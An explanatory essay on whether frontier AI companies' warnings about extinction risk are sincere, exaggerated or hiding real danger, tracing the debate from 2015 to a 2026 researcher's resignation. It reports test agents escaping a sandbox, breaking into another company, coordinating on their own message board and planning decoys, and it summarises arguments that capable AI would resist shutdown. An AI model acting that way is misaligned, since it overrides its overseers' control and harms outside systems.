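# Are AI Companies' Warnings About AI Risk Sincere or Hype? The Public Debate and Its Effects

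## What the warnings say and what critics accuse the companies of

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Leaders and employees of these companies have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. Several company heads signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics do not believe them. Some think the warnings are advertising, an attempt to win favorable laws, or a distraction from the harm AI already does. Others think the companies are hiding how dangerous their systems already are.

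The argument grew much louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in a public post saying AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Legum (2026) reported in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Amodei feared AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also called for caution. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, both men wanted regulation and independent testing of the strongest models before release. President Donald Trump called talk of a risk to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

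### What could go wrong

The most serious warnings are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Such a catastrophe could happen in two main ways.

One warning is about loss of control. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and the model may end up with goals they did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one might try to stop people from switching it off or taking away its computers, because either would interfere with almost any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want to stop the race to build superhuman AI, defend a version of this argument in a book and summarise it in an online companion piece, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They expect such machines to pursue goals that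 nobody intended and to have the means to kill everyone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, disagrees, arguing that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in.

The other danger is misuse, which can happen even when an AI system obeys its user. A terrorist might use such a system to design a virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects.

Neither route requires a machine that matches humans at everything. Critch and Krueger (2020) argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They also wrote that the systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's survival, so the warnings have always been mostly about systems that companies have yet to build.

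Present harms, by contrast, are the damage that AI systems already do: bias, fraud, surveillance, job loss, the copying of creative work, and pollution. Present harms and existential risk are less separate than the debate suggests. Critch and Krueger pointed out that today's disputes over fairness and accountability could become questions of survival once AI has a much larger part in running the world.

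### Two opposite accusations

Critics who say "the AI industry lies" can mean either of two contrary things. The exaggeration charge is that companies overstate AI's power or danger because doing so profits them, while the concealment charge is that they hide or play down dangers they know of.

Jensen Huang made the first accusation in a television interview that September. Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips that much of the AI industry uses. As Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Huang put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at zero and called the predictions "irresponsible". The warnings made no sense to him given who was making them, so he concluded that those people had ulterior reasons, though he said he did not know what the reasons were.

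The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks such accusations are false, but he distinguishes several versions. In one, companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. In another, talk of extinction draws press coverage away from plagiarism and water use. He considers the most popular version to be regulatory capture, in which frightened governments let only a few big, well-connected companies build AI.

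The concealment charge that month concerned a specific incident. Between May and July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, inside a sealed-off software environment. Some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 9 September U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal published a letter to Altman about the incident in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026). He wrote that the agents had set up their own message board and had planned to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys. Citing new reporting and research, he suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged and that the company may have limited an independent audit. He added that OpenAI appeared to be putting performance and profit first "with the knowledge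 that those changes could be detrimental to public safety". Blumenthal made these allegations in a request for records, and he himself hedged them with "may have" and "appears".

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar but broader charge, that AI companies "routinely downplay" the danger. Their example is Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They say that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left out that threat and instead listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects.

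OpenAI faced both accusations within two weeks in September 2026. Huang's criticism implies that its systems are less dangerous than Altman says, while Blumenthal's implies that they have already done worse things than OpenAI has admitted. Accordingly, Huang wanted companies to answer to existing laws, and Blumenthal wanted mandatory outside audits.

Four readings are possible once one asks both what a company says and whether it believes it.

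| | It believes what it says | It does not believe what it says |
|---|---|---|
| The company warns | Sincere alarm, correct or mistaken | Exaggeration. Example: Huang's accusation, as Hong reported it, that AI leaders spread doomsday stories for "ulterior reasons" |
| The company reassures | Sincere confidence, correct or mistaken | Concealment. Example: the accusation by U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal that OpenAI understated its agents' break-in while knowing of risks to the public |

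Real companies do not fit neatly into one cell. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Around the same time, he called the risk from existing models "low". These statements are consistent because the first is about future systems and the second is about present ones. A company could therefore exaggerate and conceal at once, by overstating the danger of future systems and playing down accidents with present ones. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point to the Associated Press. She said the turn towards unproven threats draws attention away from uncontrolled hacking incidents, among other things, which suits Silicon Valley.

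The thousands of people who work at these firms also believe the warnings to different degrees. Some, but not all, are terrified, so "Anthropic believes" is at best shorthand for what its leaders think.

### Belief, gain and truth

When a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof is about to fail, the homeowner can ask whether the roofer believes it, whether the roofer gains from saying it, and whether it is true. Any combination of answers is possible, so an honest roofer may be wrong and a dishonest one who never inspected the roof may be right by chance.

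Much of the dispute over AI warnings comes from people answering one of these questions with evidence about another. Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, quoted that line and replied that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". These claims are compatible, because Coxon was describing what his colleagues believe, while Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, was describing what the companies gain. Serazio also allows that the risks may be real.

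Each question also needs different evidence. The evidence of what executives believe is what they said before they had anything to sell, what they write in private and what they give up. Revenues, share prices and draft laws show what they gain. Judging whether AI is in fact dangerous requires looking at how the systems behave in tests, how fast they improve and whether the arguments about loss of control are sound. A 2013 transcript of Amodei worrying about superintelligence, which Alexander produces, is good evidence of Amodei's beliefs but hardly evidence about superintelligence itself.

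### When the source matters

Judging a claim true or false by its source instead of the evidence for it is the genetic fallacy, as in "Anthropic profits from fear, so AI is safe". Whether talk of danger is profitable doesn't determine whether the danger is real. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that executives may be using fear to sell, or posing as the good guys to please worried lawmakers, but argue that such questions "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave".

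Who makes a claim does not settle whether it is true, and this applies to every side of the debate. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, argued that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "we should believe them". His argument also relies on who is speaking. The sceptics have interests as well. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by selling chips to the AI industry, and a slowdown would hurt it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations" of their own were amplifying the claim that AI safety is a "psyop". None of this makes Nvidia's Huang wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who reject most of the sceptics' arguments in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, decline to say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. That is the correct policy,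 though they also promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

But there is a limit to how far readers can ignore the source. They can follow the reasoning about goals and off-switches and look for flaws in it, whoever wrote it. When a company reports that an unreleased model tried to escape during a test, though, almost nobody outside the company can check. Readers have only the company's word, and how much they should trust it depends on what the company would have said if nothing had happened.

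As a hypothetical example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, and the company is 90% likely to warn if it is. If the company would warn only 10% of the time when there is no danger, a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%. But if warnings are good for business, so that the company would issue one 80% of the time even when there is no danger, the same warning should raise the estimate only to about 11%.

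The motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not push the listener's estimate below the initial 10%. A warning would be evidence against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when their systems were harmless, and critics who accuse them of exaggerating do not usually claim that. Doubts about a source's motive are a reason to look for other evidence. The same reasoning applies to a company that says all is well, since its reassurance is almost no evidence of safety if it would have reassured the public anyway.

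Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, granting that we can learn "a little" from the profit motive about how far to trust the chief executives. Although they insist on arguments, they also cite the testimony of a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, whistleblowers, and researchers who raised the alarm before the companies existed. This is reasonable, because most people will never be able to assess the technical case, and for them testimony from someone with no financial stake is more useful than testimony from a shareholder. The technology journalist Casey Newton, in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), called the companies "lousy messengers" on safety but said it would still be foolish to ignore them.

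### Lies and other ways to profit from a warning

If a chief executive announces that the company's next model might escape human control, critics who call this "hype" could be accusing the executive of several different things, some much worse than others.

If the executive privately thinks this is impossible and says it to win investors, it is a lie. If the executive thinks the odds are one in a thousand but talks as though they were one in two, the executive is exaggerating a real worry.

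The executive may also sincerely believe the warning and profit from it anyway. This is probably common in AI. People who doubt that AI will amount to much do not found companies to build it, and investors do not fund the doubters who try. Those left in charge tend to believe that the technology is enormously powerful, which makes it easy to believe that it is also dangerous. But people are slow to question a belief that makes them rich, so an executive's sincerity is weak evidence that the warning is accurate.

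Last, a company may time a true statement to its advantage. ABC News described Anthropic and OpenAI treating Coxon's resignation as a chance to show off their safety work and look like the cautious market leaders, just when both needed capital ahead of stock-market listings. That description could be accurate even if everything the companies said was true.

Showing that someone is lying takes more evidence than showing that a warning helps sell a product. Sales are enough to show the second, but an accusation of lying needs evidence, such as an internal message, that the person privately believes something different from what they say in public. Huang inferred ulterior reasons from warnings that made no sense to him, but Amodei and Altman may believe those warnings.

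## How belief and suspicion have alternated since 2015

The founders of OpenAI gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting it. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so Altman was not writing for the press, but he did want help from Musk, who was rich and already feared AI.

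OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk, Altman and others pledging $1 billion. The founders wrote in their announcement that human-level AI could benefit society enormously, or damage it enormously if built or used badly. They thought a laboratory that owed nothing to shareholders could put everyone's interests first. Altman was more flippant on stage. The Capital Brief opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes him telling a 2015 conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

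Most people in the field didn't believe in the danger. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its yearly Luddite Award to AI "alarmists", including Musk and Stephen Hawking. The label implied that they wanted to stop the technology, whereas today's critics say AI companies use warnings to sell it. That charge would not have fit OpenAI then, because it had nothing to sell yet.

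In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. That year it also held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which some researchers took for a publicity stunt. Dario Amodei, who worked there, had entered the field in 2014 and was studying its risks by 2016. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered it by leaving OpenAI with several colleagues and founding Anthropic in 2021. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, an OpenAI executive who warned about AI was also talking about the company's main product.

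### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

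Suspicion followed within days, first from researchers who study the harm AI does to people now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited. They replied that the letter was fearmongering that fed AI hype, and that it left out exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Gebru and Mitchell had both led Google's AI ethics team until the company pushed them out after a dispute over that paper, so they had little reason to trust what the industry said about responsibility. Musk's signature looked odd for another reason, because he had registered his own AI company that same month and a six-month pause would have given it time to catch up.

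The letter's main demand would have hurt the leading laboratories, however, and their leaders mostly rejected it. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still maintains that a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend) to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

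Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, became a more disinterested source of warnings that May, when he left Google to speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recounts that Hinton had once believed general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner, and that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a small nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its one sentence reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." This time the company heads Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, along with hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign.

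Critics pointed out that the one-sentence statement committed its signatories to nothing, whereas a six-month pause would have been a real sacrifice. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement that speakers give up nothing to make, whether or not it is true. Altman had also told reporters the week before that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation, though he soon took that back. On 2 June *The Atlantic* published Matteo Wong's article "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", and later that month the journal *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI was causing harm today.

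All of this explains why people doubted Altman, but it applies much less to Hinton, who had just given up his job, and to the many professors on the list who had no AI company to promote.

### The accusation moves to the right

At first, the charge of exaggeration came mainly from people on the left and in AI ethics. Investors took it up next. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI start-ups, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* a week after the extinction statement. He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, in which Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wicked and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal liquor. He argued that some people who warn about AI are sincere, like the Baptists, while the chief executives asking for regulation are like the bootleggers and want protection from competitors.

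In October Andreessen listed "existential risk" among his enemies' ideas in a manifesto. Ng, who had earlier called the people worried about AI silly, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring about rules that would hurt their rivals. At the end of that month President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, which turned an argument among technologists into a partisan one.

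Republican politicians soon joined in. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, said that the heads of well-placed companies often came to talk about terrible dangers and demand quick regulation, and he worried that the result would help those same companies. He repeated this message as vice president at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to win favorable rules.

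Andreessen and Gebru both thought AI companies were inventing dangers for money, though they would agree on almost nothing else. Gebru thought talk of extinction helped companies escape rules on what they were already doing, while Andreessen thought it would lead to too many rules for the industry. By 2025, people at both ends of American politics were accusing AI companies of inventing dangers for money.

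In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blamed the backlash partly on bad messengers. He wrote that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and that they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He had signed the extinction statement himself at the height of that period. He was just as unhappy with the swing the other way. In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted, he called the "vacillation" unfortunate, because fashion doesn't affect the technology and the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

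### The insiders who spoke before Coxon

While politicians were losing interest in the danger, people inside the companies kept raising it, and increasingly directed their warnings at their own employers. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril". Leike's post is hard to read as an advertisement for OpenAI. It also didn't spread very widely, with 6.1 million views by Lichtenberg's count, compared with roughly 1 million for Sharma's.

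Meanwhile, AI was improving quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The Hugging Face break-in followed in summer 2026. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests and got into real computer systems, and that the two companies announced their incidents about a week apart. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed a letter asking the U.S. government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

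### The resignation of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Right after his line about what AI's builders "earnestly believe", he told sceptics, "This is not a marketing stunt."

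Coxon's argument was narrower than most of the headlines. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and private companies should not be making that choice alone. He told reporters that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to.

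According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon also said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned OpenAI shares, however, so his posts benefited him financially if frightening the public makes AI companies more valuable. If it makes them less valuable, he lost money on those shares as well as giving up his Anthropic ones.

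The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

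Nobody can check a figure like 10% against past cases, because there are none. It is a personal judgment, and it best supports Coxon's claim about what people at the company believe. Hubinger's second admission is harder to explain as salesmanship. A company that wanted to look powerful and trustworthy before selling shares to the public would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

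Other insiders backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that concern generally rose with seniority. He said people kept building anyway because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the U.S. government's center for testing AI, also supported him, saying that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. The same week, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the whole thing as a "doom loop".

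### Why this warning spread

None of this was news to people who followed AI. Gizmodo called it "not-at-all breaking news" and was "gobsmacked" by the size of the reaction, noting that Coxon himself had said he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders think. Yet the thread had 169 million views after five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, had promised a bill to pause AI development.

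Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, compared the earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he argues that the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics had dried the ground, and that fear is a simple story that holds people's attention. Lichtenberg also points to data centers. Few people had objected to them in 2023, but by September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Many people were already angry at the AI industry before Coxon gave them a stronger reason to be.

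Lichtenberg's other explanation is the availability cascade, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves, so belief grows without new evidence. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 169 million views don't make Coxon's warning more likely to be true than Sharma's, which got about 1 million.

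Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI for decades, claims in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined the industry, and that an organised network helped him time and spread his announcement. Goertzel alleges a "media manipulation strategy" but concedes that the fear "seems heartfelt". If he is right about Coxon's past, it would be misleading to portray Coxon as an innocent programmer shocked by what he found at work. But Coxon's sincerity would be easier to believe, since he would have held the fear before any AI company paid him.

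### Amodei's essay and its reception

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The 3,800-word essay opens with the diseases AI might cure, then explains that he had changed his mind and no longer thought investing in safety was enough. He now believed the whole industry had to slow the rate at which its models improved. Around the same time, he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

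He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought people were dismissing too easily because it did little damage. He believed more capable agents with the same bad behavior could have caused a catastrophe, and wrote that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept at once, followed by coordination between companies and between governments. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting. He also mentioned that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

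His rivals soon agreed, and within nine hours all four of the biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose company rents data-center capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right," according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said that he too wanted to "pace the frontier" and would also let in outside evaluators. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind, joined them. Only Musk, of these four men, had signed the pause letter in March 2023.

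Endorsing a slowdown that binds nobody still takes little sacrifice, and critics said so. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". From the left, Richard Seymour revived the 2023 charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that when insiders say their work could end humanity, they mean that it is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In the same month, Trump said "HOAX" and Huang suspected ulterior motives, so the accusation again came from both political sides within days.

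Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", which is more than he would say for Altman or Musk. But he objects that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his fears because he "is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also doubts that anyone can read the essay neutrally, since readers will find support in it for what they already think of Amodei, whether they consider him responsible or a huckster.

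### The stock-market listing and the second essay

Two months of headlines about extinction did not stop Anthropic from going public in November. It is unclear whether the headlines helped, because Anthropic had other things to show investors. Karpf had pointed out in September that the company had two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI.

Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei published a second essay, in which he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days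 after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei also set out principles for a federal law but repeated that a full pause was "infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei had spent the autumn under attack for frightening people, but the essay also drew criticism from Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares his fears and found him too reassuring. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and the assurance that things will go well if everyone does their job. He says Amodei asserts this point more than he argues for it.

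### Why the suspicion persists

The timing of the companies' warnings does a lot to sustain suspicion. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in which both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control. In the same two weeks, both released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed confidentially to go public.

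Coincidences like this are weaker evidence than they seem, because these companies launch products and raise money often. If a company has one major launch or funding round every two months, and a critic counts any warning within two weeks before or after one as suspicious, then nearly half of all warnings issued at random would count as suspicious. A fair test would check whether warnings cluster around launches more than they would by chance, and would exclude warnings whose timing the company did not choose, such as Coxon's.

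Readers have also learned to expect a company behind any story about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen at Oxford's Reuters Institute, analysed 760 British news articles about AI from 2018. It found that nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The sample covered AI news of all kinds and predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show who was behind later stories about extinction. But someone who had read such coverage for years could reasonably suspect that companies were behind those stories too.

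The record of other industries also gives good reasons to distrust corporations in general. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the big American cigarette makers had deceived the public about smoking for about fifty years. From the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming accurately, while the company publicly cast doubt on it. But cigarette makers and oil companies hid the dangers of their products, so their record supports the charge that AI companies conceal risks far better than the charge that they exaggerate them. Theranos is a closer match for exaggeration. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised hundreds of millions of dollars by overstating what her blood-testing machine could do, though she never claimed to investors that it might be deadly.

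The accusation also persists because critics can make almost any evidence fit it. They can call it hype when Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%, and a cover-up when he calls the risk from existing models low. They can attribute a delay to public relations and a launch to greed. The companies' admirers can do the same, treating a delay as proof of good conscience and a launch as regrettable but necessary to stay in the race. Anyone who can fit every possible action to their existing view learns nothing from what the companies do.

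Karpf's criticism is better than most because he named something Amodei could have done differently, which was to delay going public. Amodei's decision not to delay counts in Karpf's favor. A critic who had asked in September for a pause in training would have got a delay of at least six weeks.

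## The view that the warnings are advertising

Critics who think AI companies use fear to sell AI often call the practice criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a February 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

Vinsel was criticizing the critics of technology, not companies. LeCun (2023) called the essay excellent and described criti-hype as academic and other work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers, and so mirrors the hype of its promoters. Suppose a start-up claims that its software can read people's emotions from their faces, and a worried professor writes a book about governments using it to control whole populations. The professor attacks the start-up but accepts its claim that the software works. *To Be, Or Not To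 Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating such products, reports that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion-reading software as a tool of mass manipulation, until campaigners turned lawmakers' attention to the harm it was already doing.

Vinsel criticized scholars again in a 2024 essay. According to NEPC's summary, *Start Where the Pain Is*, he faulted progressive academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology but choose to study whatever new invention is fashionable, often before many people use it.

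By 2026 critics were applying the term "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin that an industry asserting that its own product could wipe out humanity is "exactly what is meant by" the term. Vinsel used it slightly differently, to describe credulous critics who had nothing to sell, whereas an AI company that exaggerates its product's dangers would be doing its own marketing.

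The older meaning is still useful because it applies to many of the industry's opponents. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that protesters who treat AI as a single, autonomous menace end up repeating the companies' own claims about how powerful it is. On this view, someone who marches against OpenAI because they believe it is about to build a godlike AI is giving the company free publicity.

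### From danger to value

A warning can work as an advertisement only if people who hear that a product is dangerous conclude that it is valuable. Some critics argue that people do, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix write that "proclaiming that a technology can destroy civilization implicitly certifies its immense power", and therefore its market value. Michael Serazio, a media scholar, makes a similar argument in Fortune: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

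The press then repeats the companies' claims. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) cites an observation from the 1990s that journalists depend on companies for information about new products and adopt their language. It adds that AI executives supply both a hopeful story and a frightening one, and that either makes the technology sound momentous when newspapers print it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) says that news organizations benefit too, and lists publicity and investment among the benefits to technology companies.

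Finally, the warnings lead investors to put in more money, businesses to buy the product so they don't fall behind, and engineers to apply for jobs at the company that seems to be making history.

The advertising theory is weakest in assuming that a more powerful model is more valuable to buyers. Buyers pay for power they can direct, so the kind of danger a company announces matters a great deal. A company that warns that criminals could use its model to break into banks is also telling banks that the model is very good at finding holes in their security. But if the company warns that the model might stop obeying its owner, it is describing a defect. AI companies give both kinds of warning, and the advertising theory explains the one about criminals much better.

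The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the claim that AI is powerful. In their book *The AI Con* (May 2025), they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing label for many different kinds of automation, and that it encourages people to see understanding where there is none. They reject the views of both optimists and people who predict doom, because both groups imagine AI as one autonomous force. Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings are "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

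If Bender and Hanna are right, the warnings are false advertising. But the warnings could still be advertising if Bender and Hanna are wrong, because companies can also advertise power that their products really have. Calling claims of such power "unsubstantiated" also became harder to defend, at least for hacking, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Sincere salesmen

In the strong version of the advertising theory, executives don't believe their warnings and issue them to make money. In the functional version, the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the executives believe them.

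Defenders of the strong version mostly offer evidence about what executives gain. Westerstrand and colleagues are more careful than most. They apply the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standard of truthfulness, which requires speakers to mean what they say. They point out that Altman warns about superhuman AI while running a company whose mission is to build it, and that OpenAI lobbied to weaken European rules while publicly calling for regulation. They conclude that truthfulness is "often lacking", but concede that some speakers are probably sincere and that nobody can settle the matter without access to their inner motives. Their examples show that Altman had a reason to exaggerate, and perhaps that he was a hypocrite, but not that he was pretending to be afraid.

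The AI industry also did not invent the fear of extinction, although the summary of science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* comes close to suggesting that it did, calling extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". New Lines Magazine's 2023 essay *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the fear to LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, six years before OpenAI existed. The essay allows that a cynic could see alarm as a way for rich men such as Elon Musk to stay in the news, but adds that they "might actually believe it".

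Seymour doesn't doubt that people like Coxon and Hubinger speak "in good faith", and he thinks their belief makes the sales pitch work. In his account, the pitch is that if AI might kill everyone, conscientious people must build it before wicked people do, and they will need an enormous amount of money.

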